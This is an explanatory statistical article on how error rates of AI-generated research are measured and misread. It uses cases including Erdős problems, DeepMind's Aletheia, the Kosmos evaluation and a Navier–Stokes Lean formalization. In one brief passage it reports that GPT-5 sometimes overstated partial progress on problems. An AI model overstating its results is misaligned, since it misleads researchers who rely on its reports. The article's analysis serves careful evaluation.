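# Error Rates of AI-Generated Research: Denominators, Base Rates and Human Comparisons

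## What a reported error rate says and what it leaves out

AI systems now produce a good deal of research, including mathematical proofs, data analyses and literature reviews with long reference lists. Some of it is wrong, and researchers, companies and journalists regularly publish figures for how much. An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of items that could have been wrong, but readers often get only the number of errors. Even a complete fraction doesn't show how many of the remaining items anyone checked. One example is the three of 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew in October 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

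Forty cases of a disease are a larger share of a village's population than of a city's, and in either place the count is hard to interpret without knowing how many people doctors tested. Epidemiologists know this problem well. Many of the tools for interpreting error rates come from epidemiology and survey statistics, and the basic ones require only division.

### Claims, outputs and two kinds of rate

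A *claim* is one statement that a person can judge right or wrong, such as a theorem, a measured result or a citation. An *output* is a whole document or answer from an AI system, which may contain many claims. Suppose an AI-written paper has 50 references and one of them does not exist. Counting claims gives one wrong citation in 50, while counting outputs gives one faulty paper out of one.

An *overturned claim* is a public claim that its makers later withdrew or that others showed to be wrong. Overturned claims are fairly easy to count because a withdrawal or refutation usually leaves a public trace. Wrong claims in general are much harder to count, since a false theorem that nobody has read closely looks just like a true one. The *true error rate* is the share of all claims in a defined set that are wrong, whether or not anyone has noticed. The *reported error rate* is the share that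 a study or news story gives, and it depends on who checked the claims and which ones they checked. Readers usually want the true rate and have to estimate it from the reported one.

The *denominator* is the bottom half of the fraction: the full set of attempts, outputs or claims out of which someone counts the errors.

Many of the best-documented cases come from mathematics, where proofs can be checked through *formalization*, which means writing a theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. A passed check shows that the proof holds for the statement as coded, but that statement may not be the one the mathematician had in mind, as Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research*.

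### Thirty overturned results

Suppose a newspaper reports that experts have overturned 30 AI-generated results. The story and all its figures, including those that follow, are invented.

The 30 results that the experts have overturned are 75% of the total if AI systems have published 40 results, but only 0.75% if they have published 4,000. The newspaper could print the same headline and interview the same experts in both cases.

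Neither percentage is good or bad in itself, because people also publish wrong results. The *human base rate* is the share of comparable human-made claims that are wrong by the same definition. To measure it, researchers need a *control*, or comparison group, which here is human work that the same kind of expert judges in the same way. This is feasible; *To Err Is Human* (2025), for example, uses a language model to count mistakes in published papers on AI. In the invented story, human results of the same kind might fail at 2% or at 40%. The table adds a middle case, in which AI systems published 200 results.

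| AI results published | Share overturned | If human results fail at 2% | If human results fail at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 75% | People would have about 1 failure; the AI rate is 37.5 times the human one | People would have 16 failures; the AI rate is nearly twice the human one |
| 200 | 15% | People would have 4 failures; the AI rate is 7.5 times the human one | People would have 80 failures; the AI rate is less than half the human one |
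| 4,000 | 0.75% | People would have 80 failures; the AI rate is less than half the human one | People would have 1,600 failures; the AI rate is about a fiftieth of the human one |

Every cell of that table starts from the same 30 overturned results. With 40 publications, the AI systems do worse than people under either assumed human error rate, though being nearly twice as bad would lead to quite different decisions than being almost forty times as bad. With 4,000 publications, the AI systems do better under either rate. With 200, whether they do better or worse depends on which human rate is used.

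Thirty failures are 2% of 1,500 results and 40% of 75. If the AI systems published fewer than 75 results, they did worse than people even by the lenient standard of 40%. If they published more than 1,500, they did better even by the strict standard of 2%. Between those numbers, a reader needs to know the human base rate to tell whether 30 failures is a poor record or a good one.

### Three questions an error rate may answer

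People who ask about the error rate of AI-generated research may have different questions in mind, and figures that answer one can be useless for another.

To decide how far to trust an AI-generated theorem before building on it, a mathematician needs the true error rate among claims from the same system, in the same field, that have had the same amount of checking. She doesn't need the human base rate, because a theorem with a 10% chance of being false is equally risky whether people make errors more or less often than that.

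An average over everything the system published may also mislead her. Suppose that half of the 4,000 results came with a formal Lean proof, and that experts overturned 2 of those and 28 of the rest. The overall error rate is still 0.75%, but it is 0.1% for the formalized results and 1.4% for the others, and she should use whichever figure fits her theorem. Error rates can also vary by subject. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) cites a study in which ChatGPT fabricated only 0.6% of the academic references it gave on scientific topics with a broad, established consensus, considerably less than in earlier studies. Shao calls this evidence episodic, and it would be rash to assume the 0.6% holds for a topic where experts disagree or have written little.

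A journal editor or a funder may instead want to know whether AI does worse than people. That takes an error rate for AI work and one for a human control, with both sets of results checked equally hard. Suppose AI and humans each produce 4,000 results in the same year, and experts who are suspicious of machines check every AI result but only 400 of the human ones. They overturn 30 AI results and 8 human ones. Divided by all 4,000 results, the AI rate is almost four times the human rate. Among the results the experts checked, however, the rate is 0.75% for AI and 2% for humans, so the humans did worse if those 400 results were a fair sample.

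In one respect, though, comparing AI with people requires less accurate data than answering the mathematician's question. If the experts miss half of all errors in both the AI and the human work, and never mark a correct result as wrong, both measured rates will be half the true rates, but the ratio between them will be correct. A study can therefore show fairly well whether AI does better or worse than people while getting both absolute rates wrong. The mathematician, who needs the absolute rate, would underestimate it by a factor of two.

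A developer, or a government that follows the technology, may want to know whether a system is improving. This requires at least two error rates from different dates, with the same definition of an error, problems of similar difficulty and similar effort by the checkers. Suppose experts overturned 10 of 200 AI results last year and 30 of 4,000 this year. The number of overturned results tripled, but the rate fell from 5% to 0.75%. The system may have improved. The lower rate could also be due to easier problems this year, or to experts having had a year to find errors in last year's results and only a few weeks for this year's.

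Such trends need careful reading even when the denominator is excellent. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, for references to papers that do not exist. In a letter to *The Lancet*, which Retraction Watch summarised, they reported that one paper in 2,828 had such references in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The reported rate rose from about 0.04% to about 0.36%.

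The denominator is all biomedical papers, whoever or whatever wrote them, so the rate can rise because more authors use AI, even if AI systems haven't got worse at citing. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the share of papers written with AI went from 1% to 20% while the systems' rate of fabricated references halved. The literature would still have ten times as many affected papers per thousand. The audit is good evidence on whether readers of biomedicine meet more fabricated references than they used to, but it can't show whether any given system is improving.

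### The five parts of an error rate

Every error rate involves five choices: what counts as an error, what denominator to use, which claims to check, who or what checks them, and what to compare the rate with. Changing any one of these can change what a reader should conclude from the 30 overturned results.

An error rate depends on what counts as an error. Suppose that of the 30 errors, 12 were false theorems, 10 were gaps in a proof that someone later repaired, and 8 were true results that were already known. Counting only the false theorems gives 12 out of 4,000, or 0.3%, less than half the headline rate of 0.75%. Real cases can be harder to classify. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean formalization. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in Hindustan Times, reports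 that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the proof in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a correct solution. Whether this case counts as an error depends on whether one is counting wrong theorems or papers whose formal proof doesn't match the text.

An error rate depends on its denominator. Suppose the 4,000 published results came out of 20,000 attempts, and the other 16,000 attempts led nowhere. Experts still overturned 0.75% of the published results. But if we count those 30 overturned results along with the 16,000 unsuccessful attempts, about 80% of all attempts failed to produce a lasting result. Both figures are correct, but a press office would probably cite the first and a critic the second.

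Some researchers report the outcome of every problem they tried. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how four mathematicians tested AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and refines computer programs to search for solutions, on 67 problems. The system improved on the best known result in 23, equalled it in 36 and fell short in 8. Companies have been less open. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten new results, but Willison (2026), a software developer, noted on his blog that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had paid to work on without reaching a solution. This omission fits the "big sea of unreported failures" that the mathematician Terence Tao described to Quanta.

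A reported error rate also depends on how the checked results were chosen. So far the example has mostly assumed that experts read every result. Suppose they read only 300 of the 4,000 and found 30 wrong and 270 right. If they drew the 300 at random, the best estimate of the true error rate is 10%, or about 400 wrong results. If they picked the 300 that looked most doubtful, the true rate is probably lower. Without any assumption about the unread results, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.75%, if they are all right, to just over 93%, if they are all wrong. The top of that range is implausible, but ruling it out requires a judgement about the unread results, and the count of 30 gives no basis for that judgement.

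Some proofs take far more work to formalize than others, so the computer-checked proofs in a collection are also unlikely to be a random sample of the whole. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes an AI-generated proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep earlier result that nobody had yet formalized.

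The experts who check results sometimes reject a correct one or accept a wrong one, so the 30 overturned results may include a few sound theorems, and the 3,970 still standing may include some false ones. Sometimes the experts cannot decide. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes how Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, with hundreds of pages of reasoning and extensive computer calculations. After years of review, the referees at *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify the whole proof, and Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it. In a tally of overturned results, a proof in that state would be counted among those still standing.

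The human error rates of 2% and 40% in the example might both be accurate, for different groups of people. Referees have removed some of the errors from papers in a leading journal, but first drafts have had no such review. An AI manuscript that a company posts without outside review is more like a first draft, so comparing its error rate with the journal's measures the effect of refereeing as well as the difference between AI and human authors.

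## What counts as an error, and how the rate is computed

Real tallies can mix more kinds of failure than the false theorems, repaired gaps and already known results of the invented newspaper story.

### Flaws in results, arguments and citations

The clearest error is a false conclusion, such as a theorem that has a counterexample or a reported effect that doesn't exist. Any work that builds on that conclusion is then in doubt.

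A true conclusion can also rest on a broken argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a small example, the theorem that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. This is true because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1), and neither factor is negative in that range. Their deliberately bad proof squares the wrong factor, giving p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that formula gives −1, while the true value is 1. The theorem is still safe to use, but the proof doesn't support it, and anyone who reuses the factorization will get wrong answers.

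Whether to call this a broken argument or a repairable gap depends on how hard it is to fix, and here the fix takes a minute. In a long research paper, a similar slip might take an afternoon to fix or invalidate the whole approach, and often nobody knows which until someone tries to fix it. Some proofs that count as broken in the week of publication will therefore count as repaired a year later. Some evaluations use more than two grades. First Proof, which tests AI systems on research problems in mathematics, uses four.

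A citation is wrong if the cited paper does not exist or does not support the sentence that cites it. Either error may leave the conclusion unaffected. The PubMed audit counted only references to papers that do not exist, so its rates do not measure how many papers cite real work wrongly. Someone has to read the cited paper to find that kind of error.

### Results that were already known

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists more than a thousand of them on a website and marks each one as open or solved. According to The Decoder, "open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", and that all of them had been open for decades. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough'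 Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had not known about.

Sawhney and Sellke (2025), two of the people who ran the search, later described it in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*. They gave GPT-5 every problem the site listed as open and told it to search the internet for solutions or partial progress. It found published solutions to ten. One, to a 1958 question about polynomials, had been in print since 1961. They saw no case in which GPT-5 pretended to have found a correct reference, though it sometimes overstated partial progress.

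A reviewer would record no errors in these ten results if counting false theorems, but ten out of ten if counting unfounded claims of novelty. Counting novelty claims also requires deciding whose errors they were. It would be odd to hold them against GPT-5, because it had done roughly what its users asked, which was to search the literature, and the false statement was in Weil's post.

In another case an AI system did write a proof, but the problem had already been solved. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of Erdős problem 333 on Christmas morning. He and his friend Liam Price had obtained it from an AI model, and they believed 333 was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own before any human. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had solved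 it himself in a 1977 paper. By 4 January 2026 the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier proof. AI systems have since solved much more prominent open problems, including Erdős's unit distance problem in May 2026, so the October episode is a poor guide to what they can do now.

Whether a result counts as an error can depend on how it is labelled. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 of the problems that Bloom's site listed as open. The team's AI system had solved four and found old, forgotten solutions to nine more. If the team had announced all 13 as newly solved, nine of the 13 announcements, or 69%, would have been wrong. It reported the two groups separately, so those nine were not errors.

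A later search may also find an old proof of a result that everyone thought was new, but a result judged unoriginal rarely turns out to be new. The number of results known to be unoriginal in any fixed set will therefore mostly grow as people keep looking.

### A formal proof that doesn't match the printed one

Bastounis and colleagues found the mismatch between the written proof and the Lean formalization announced in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

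To formalize a written proof with an AI system, someone states the theorem correctly in Lean and gives the system the proof. The system writes a Lean version and revises it until it passes Lean's check. Passing establishes the theorem, but not that the Lean proof follows the written one. A system that runs into a mistake in the written proof can get past it by finding a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with the faulty polynomial proof. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to turn it into Lean, it returned a correct proof that compiled and gave the right factorization.

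In the Navier–Stokes case, they document two discrepancies in detail. Lemma 8.6 of the written paper controls the derivatives of one function up to order m by assuming a bound on m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem assumes a bound on m + 5 derivatives, so it is weaker and does not confirm the estimate as printed. The other discrepancy is in inequality 10.19, which limits the size of a term involving pressure. The printed limit depends on one measure of the local velocity, while the Lean version also depends on how steeply the velocity changes. The two arguments also use different techniques.

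Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times calls the problem "unlikely to be fatal" and reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. That is plausible. If it is true, both proofs would be useful, but nobody has yet checked the written one by computer.

Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), before the mismatch came to light, believed that the proof was technically correct. A tally of computer-checked proofs would have to list the written one as "unchecked", and a tally that allowed only "right" and "wrong" could not include it. The mismatch matters most to people who want to learn from the written argument, which is already difficult. James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR that it had been "very difficult to really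 extract any human understanding" from the 166 pages.

A mismatch in the theorem may be more serious than one in the proof. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LeanReviewBench*, mention an OpenAI manuscript whose theorem concerns a two-dimensional simplicial complex, a shape made by gluing triangles together. The Lean version omits the two-dimensional requirement, as OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation. How much this matters depends on the role of the missing condition. If it was an assumption, the Lean theorem covers more cases than the printed one, but if it was part of the conclusion, the Lean theorem establishes less.

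Qiu and colleagues also assembled 197 pairs of informal and formal statements from 18 Lean projects, and in 110 of them, or 56%, the two did not match. The team found its examples by searching the projects' histories for likely discrepancies, and it left out several repositories that OpenAI and Anthropic maintain, so 56% is not the failure rate of formalization.

A rate can change greatly depending on what counts as an error. In spring 2026, Meta said it had used AI to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Meta's paper said that the system had formalized 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy, who took part in the Lean community's discussion of the project, could not find one without a fatal error and put the figure at 0%. Meta's team had relied mainly on other AI systems to judge whether the code matched the books. McCarthy's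 verdict is one reader's view of one book, but other Lean users also criticized the project harshly.

### Steps, claims and papers

Even with an agreed definition of an error, the rate depends on the unit. Suppose that each step of a proof is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. A step is then right with probability 1 − e, and all n steps are right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The probability that the proof contains at least one error is

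1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If each step of a proof independently has a probability e = 0.1% of being wrong, a proof with n = 200 steps has a probability of 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%, of containing at least one error. The same work can therefore have an error rate of 0.1% per step and about 18% per proof.

| Error rate per step | Proofs of 20 steps with an error | Proofs of 200 steps with an error | Proofs of 2,000 steps with an error |
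|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 1% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |

Length alone can therefore make one author look much worse than another. Say people prove a set of theorems in 200 steps each, and an AI system takes 2,000 steps for each of the same theorems. If both have an error rate of 0.1% per step, about 18% of the human proofs and 86% of the AI proofs will contain at least one error. Whether this comparison is unfair to the AI system depends on the question, but the 86% is what matters to a mathematician who wants to rely on whole proofs.

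In practice, steps don't fail independently. If a tenth of the proofs have an error rate of 1% per step, perhaps because they are in a field the system handles badly, and the rest have no errors, the average is still 0.1% per step. But only about 9% of 200-step proofs contain an error, because the errors are concentrated in a few proofs. However the errors are distributed, the share of faulty proofs cannot exceed the number of steps times the average error rate per step, which here is 200 × 0.1% = 20%.

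A step also has no natural size. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) analysed 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written Lean proofs and found many unnecessary intermediate claims. Of OpenAI's proofs, 40% were longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in mathlib, Lean's main library. Lean has checked these steps, so none is wrong. But if AI systems pad their ordinary written proofs in a similar way, the padding will lower any error rate per step. One wrong step in 200 is an error rate of 0.5%, and adding 200 correct but unnecessary steps lowers it to 0.25% without improving the proof.

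### What the Kosmos evaluation counted

One of the more informative evaluations outside mathematics is of Kosmos, an AI system from Edison Scientific. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a research goal, and it analyses data and reads papers for up to 12 hours before writing up its findings. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) took 102 statements from three of the system's reports and asked expert scientists to mark each as supported or refuted, without showing them the code or papers behind the statements. The experts found 79.4% of the statements accurate.

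The paper gives only percentages for the three types of statement. The counts below are the only whole numbers that match those percentages and add up to 102.

| Type of statement | What the expert had to decide | Accurate | Inferred count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Does my own analysis of the data reproduce it? | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | Do published studies support it? | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
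| Synthesis | Is it a reasonable inference from the report? | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

"Accurate" means something different in each of the first three rows. Experts judging a synthesis statement had instructions to accept the findings behind it as correct and do no analysis of their own, so they could approve a sensible inference from a false finding. This looks like the most lenient of the three tests, but Kosmos did worst on it. Mitchener and colleagues think this is probably because Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

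The examples of refuted statements include a false result and an overconfident reading of a true one, and each counts as one error. In the first, Kosmos reported a very strong correlation in data from mice, but the expert found only a weak one that wasn't significant. Kosmos seemed to have mixed up the values for some of the animals. In the second, polyunsaturated fats made up 31% of certain brain lipids in cooled mice and 30% in mice kept warm. Kosmos took the difference as a sign of adaptation to cold. The expert doubted that such a small shift meant anything, partly because untreated mice fell in between.

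The experts could also answer "unsure" at first. When they did so because a statement was badly worded or incomplete, the team clarified it and asked again for a definite answer. This is reasonable for testing the underlying science, but a study of how far readers can rely on the reports as written might have counted those statements as failures.

The overall 79.4% also depends on the mix of statements, more than half of which were data analysis. If half had been synthesis and the rest split evenly between the other two types, the same three accuracy rates would have given about 71%. The 57.9% for synthesis is the more relevant figure for a reader who wants the new conclusions rather than the supporting calculations.

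The error rate is higher per document than per claim. According to Mitchener and colleagues, a typical Kosmos report contains three or four "discovery narratives" with about 25 claims each. At 79.4% accuracy, each narrative would contain about five inaccurate claims on average. If errors were independent, only about one narrative in 300 would have none.

The evaluation had no human comparison group, so the figures cannot show whether Kosmos is more or less accurate than the scientists whose work it imitates.

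### How uncertain a single rate is

Suppose a reviewer checks ten claims at random and finds three errors. The measured rate is 30%, but another ten claims from the same source might easily have contained one error or five. A 95% *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range. If researchers repeated the sampling many times and calculated a range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate.

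The simplest textbook method takes the measured rate p and the number of claims n and gives p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). This works badly for small samples or rare errors. With no errors at all it gives 0% ± 0%, as though a few clean results had proved perfection. The Wilson interval is a better choice. With z = 1.96, its two ends are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For three errors in ten, p is 0.3 and n is 10. The middle of the interval is 0.356 and the margin on each side is 0.248, so it runs from about 11% to 60%. An interval that wide is nearly useless for a comparison with people, since human base rates of 15% and 55% both fall within it. Thirty errors in 100 claims would narrow the interval to about 22% to 40%, and 300 in 1,000 to about 27% to 33%.

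If the reviewer finds no errors in n claims, the upper limit on the true error rate is roughly 3/n. This *rule of three* comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of seeing no errors when the true rate is p, equal to 5% and solving for p. Finding no errors in 60 claims is therefore still consistent with a true rate of about 5%. (The Wilson interval goes up to 6% because it splits the 5% risk between its two ends.) By this standard, the reviewer would need about 300 claims without an error to rule out an error rate of 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1%.

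Kosmos made 21 errors in 102 statements, an overall error rate of 20.6% with a Wilson interval of 14% to 29%. The intervals for the separate types of statement are wider: 8% to 26% for data analysis, 8% to 36% for literature and 23% to 64% for synthesis. Synthesis is probably the weakest of the three, but 19 statements are too few to tell by how much, since changing the verdict on one of them would move the synthesis error rate by more than five percentage points.

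These intervals reflect only chance variation in which claims were sampled. They assume that the reviewer chose the claims at random and judged each one correctly.

### Errors that come together

The intervals also assume that the claims are independent, but claims from the same paper usually aren't. They may share a dataset, a definition or an early lemma, so one mistake can make several of them wrong. A mistake can also affect several papers, as when a single sign error invalidated all three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew in October 2026.

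Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household, and they correct for it with the *design effect*:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of claims from each paper, and ρ (rho) measures how strongly errors cluster within papers. It is 0 if an error in one claim makes the paper's other claims no more likely to be wrong than claims elsewhere, and 1 if the claims in each paper are either all correct or all wrong. Dividing the total number of claims by the design effect gives the number of independent claims that would carry the same information.

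If a reviewer checks 200 claims, ten from each of 20 papers, and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The sample then carries about as much information as 200/3.7, or about 54, independent claims. If the reviewer found 20 errors, a rate of 10%, the ordinary Wilson interval would run from 7% to 15%, but using 54 as the sample size widens it to about 4% to 21%. Clustering also increases the uncertainty when a reviewer finds no errors. At the same ρ, 60 correct claims, ten from each of six papers, are equivalent to only about 16 independent ones, and are consistent with an error rate of up to about 17% rather than 5%.

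The 102 Kosmos statements came from three reports, an average of 34 each. Mitchener and colleagues don't give a value for ρ, and three reports would be too few to estimate it well. Even a modest ρ of 0.1 would give a design effect of 4.3, so the statements would be equivalent to about 24 independent ones, and the interval for the overall error rate would widen to roughly 9% to 40%. Qiu and colleagues point out that their pairs are clustered too. Three of the 18 projects supplied 94 of the 197 pairs, and many pairs are earlier and later versions of the same theorem.

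A study can reduce the problem by checking fewer claims per paper across more papers. With the same ρ of 0.3, two claims from each of 100 papers would be equivalent to about 154 independent claims instead of 54, but the reviewers would have to familiarize themselves with five times as many papers.

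## Choosing the denominator: attempts, answers and published claims

Most of what an AI system produces when it works on research problems is never published. The system attempts a set of problems and answers some of them. Its maker filters the answers, often with the help of another AI system, and publishes some of those that pass. Outside experts then check some of the published claims. The denominator of an error rate can be the problems attempted, the answers produced, the answers that pass the filter, the claims published or the claims checked, and the same errors give a different rate with each.

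Suppose again that, in the invented newspaper story, AI systems attempted 20,000 problems and published 4,000 results, of which experts checked 300 and found 30 wrong. Suppose also that the systems produced answers to 12,000 of the problems, and that 5,000 of these answers passed the makers' filter. The 30 errors are 0.15% of problems attempted, 0.25% of answers produced, 0.6% of answers that passed the filter, 0.75% of results published and 10% of results checked. All but the last of these rates count unchecked work as correct, and the lowest two include even the 7,000 answers that the filter rejected.

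### The 700 Erdős problems

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives enough figures to follow a real project through most of these stages. From 2 to 9 December 2025, the Google DeepMind team ran Aletheia, a research agent built on the Gemini Deep Think model, on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. Aletheia's verifier, which checks proofs written in ordinary mathematical language, passed 212 answers as potentially correct.

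Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, then read the 212 quickly and picked 27 for specialists to examine closely. In the final count, 12 of the 212 had no clear grade, for example because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 were "meaningfully correct", the team's term for answers that addressed the question Erdős had meant to ask.

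The remaining 50 were valid proofs, but not of the intended problem, and what they proved was often trivial. The team had not given Aletheia the definitions Bloom's site uses, so its proofs often used the wrong meaning of a technical term. In other cases the website's version of a problem contained a copying error, or Erdős had stated the problem badly. Aletheia found a correct and non-trivial solution to problem 75 as listed, but the team concluded, after consulting outside experts, that Erdős's own printed version was flawed.

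| Denominator | Fundamentally flawed (137) | Technically correct (63) | Meaningfully correct (13 of the 63) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 problems attempted | 19.6% | 9.0% | 1.9% |
| 212 answers that passed the AI verifier | 64.6% | 29.7% | 6.1% |
| 200 answers with a definite grade | 68.5% | 31.5% | 6.5% |

Feng and colleagues report the percentages in the bottom row. Those in the top row are much lower because they also count the 488 problems for which no answer passed the verifier. The 19.6% assumes that none of the rejected answers was flawed, and the 1.9% assumes that none was correct. The team had too few experts to evaluate an answer to every problem, so it is unclear how many correct proofs the verifier rejected. But if the verifier is any better than chance, the answers it rejected were worse on average than those it passed, and the flawed share of everything Aletheia wrote was higher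 than 68.5%.

The bottom row also shows that experts graded about 15 answers for each of the 13 that addressed the intended question, and 50 for each of the four of those that contained anything new. Feng and colleagues point out that people who argue that AI is "accelerating science" tend to leave out the time spent checking wrong answers. The longest step in this study was finding out whether a mathematically correct answer was already in the literature and whether it addressed the right problem.

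The published claims had a much better record than the answers. At one point the team believed that nine of its solutions were new, but it kept searching the literature instead of announcing each one immediately, and found that several were not. Jiang and colleagues list five new solutions and eight old ones, while the version of 5 February 2026 lists four and nine. It seems that one of the five published claims of novelty (20%) was dropped soon after release. None of these corrections concerned a mistake in a proof.

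The assumption of one attempt per problem does not hold for problem 1051. Five mathematicians graded the original answer, and one rejected it because it skipped an important step, treating it as standard. They still disagreed after a debate, so the paper uses an answer from another run.

### Thirteen out of 700

Jiang and colleagues object that 13/700 is not a proof-success rate, because the 13 include solutions that Aletheia found in the literature and because nobody had independently established that the 700 problems were open.

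For five of the 13 problems, Aletheia found a solution that was already published. For another four, it produced its own proof, and people later found an older one. The team searched the logs of Aletheia's reasoning and saw no sign that it had copied these four, though it may have learned the ideas in training. The remaining four results were new, but two of them answered only one part of a multi-part question. The rate is therefore 0.3% for complete new solutions (2 of 700), 0.6% for anything new (4 of 700), 1.1% for correct proofs of its own, new or old (8 of 700), and 1.9% if solutions found in the literature also count (13 of 700).

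The denominator is uncertain too, since more of the listed problems may have forgotten solutions. The list also keeps changing. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* reports 685 open problems on 31 October 2025. Five weeks later there were 700, even though people were solving them.

In practice the choice of numerator matters more than the denominator. Removing the nine problems that already had solutions leaves 4 of 691, still 0.6%. Even if half of the 700 had forgotten solutions, the rate for new results would only double, to 1.1%. Counting all 13 instead of only the complete new solutions raises the rate more than sixfold.

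Auditing the labels helps, but it has to be repeated. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, reviewed an earlier version of its list and removed one problem because the answer was already in the literature. It also moved four problems to another list because people or AI systems had resolved them during 2026.

A mathematician deciding whether to read the answers that pass such a filter can still use DeepMind's 6.5%, whatever the true status of the 700 problems. But she should not take the 1.9% as Aletheia's chance of solving an open problem she cares about. Feng and colleagues think the right expert could easily have answered any of the four problems, except perhaps 1051, and that the problems had stayed open more because they were obscure than because they were hard.

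### Failures that nobody reports

Feng and colleagues reported their failures prominently on the advice of Terence Tao. In January 2026, Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon that the "strong reporting bias against disclosing negative results" was among the biggest obstacles to judging how often AI tools succeed. In a lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, he said, "Successes are announced and failures are not." Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) quote this line in *FrontierMath Erdős* and describe announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator".

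How much this bias distorts a success rate depends on how much more often people report successes than failures. Let s be the true success rate, a the share of successes that people report, and b the share of failures that they report. Among reported attempts, the success rate is then

sa / [sa + (1 − s)b]

Suppose 1% of attempts succeed, and people report every success but only 1% of failures. The reported success rate is then about 50%. If they report only 0.1% of failures, it is about 91%. The bias disappears when successes and failures are reported at the same rate, even if that rate is low, so a random tenth of all attempts would be far more useful than a complete list of successes.

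Counts of solved problems have no denominator. Scientific American reported that, according to a web page Tao had started, AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column since October 2025, mostly by searching the literature. Using data up to 30 June 2026, Jiang and colleagues count 57 problems listed there under work that AI did largely alone. The page does not record how many problems people tried, and its entries include partial, incorrect and unverified results. OpenAI did disclose how many problems were attempted for its October 2026 release, whose 722 manuscripts came from about 4,000 problems, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

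Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a public database of attempts at open problems that includes failures. Most of the attempts are by GPT-5.2 Pro. Each has a review label, such as incorrect or "technicality", which means that the answer fits the wording of the problem but misses its point. In January 2026 The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported that the database showed success rates of only 1% to 2% on Erdős problems, with the successes concentrated among the easier ones.

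That is close to DeepMind's 1.9%, but the match may be a coincidence, because most of DeepMind's 13 were old results, which the database labels separately. Contributors also choose which attempts to submit to the database, and some attempts may not have been reviewed yet. "Solved" on the site means only that the model claimed to have a solution, so a count of "solved" entries includes all such answers, right or wrong.

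The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* also gives a figure of 1% to 2%, but this is Tao's estimate of the share of open Erdős problems simple enough for the AI tools of the time to solve with minimal human help. His denominator is problems, while the database's is attempts. If a system can solve 2% of problems and succeeds on each of those half the time, only 1% of its attempts will succeed, but with enough retries it will solve the whole 2%.

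The success rate is very different in published papers. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) used an AI model to go through all 32,944 mathematics papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026. Of these, 1,712 credited AI with a substantive contribution to the mathematics. Those papers yielded 717 records of named open problems and claimed to have fully resolved 510 of them, or 71%. Jin and colleagues did not check the proofs.

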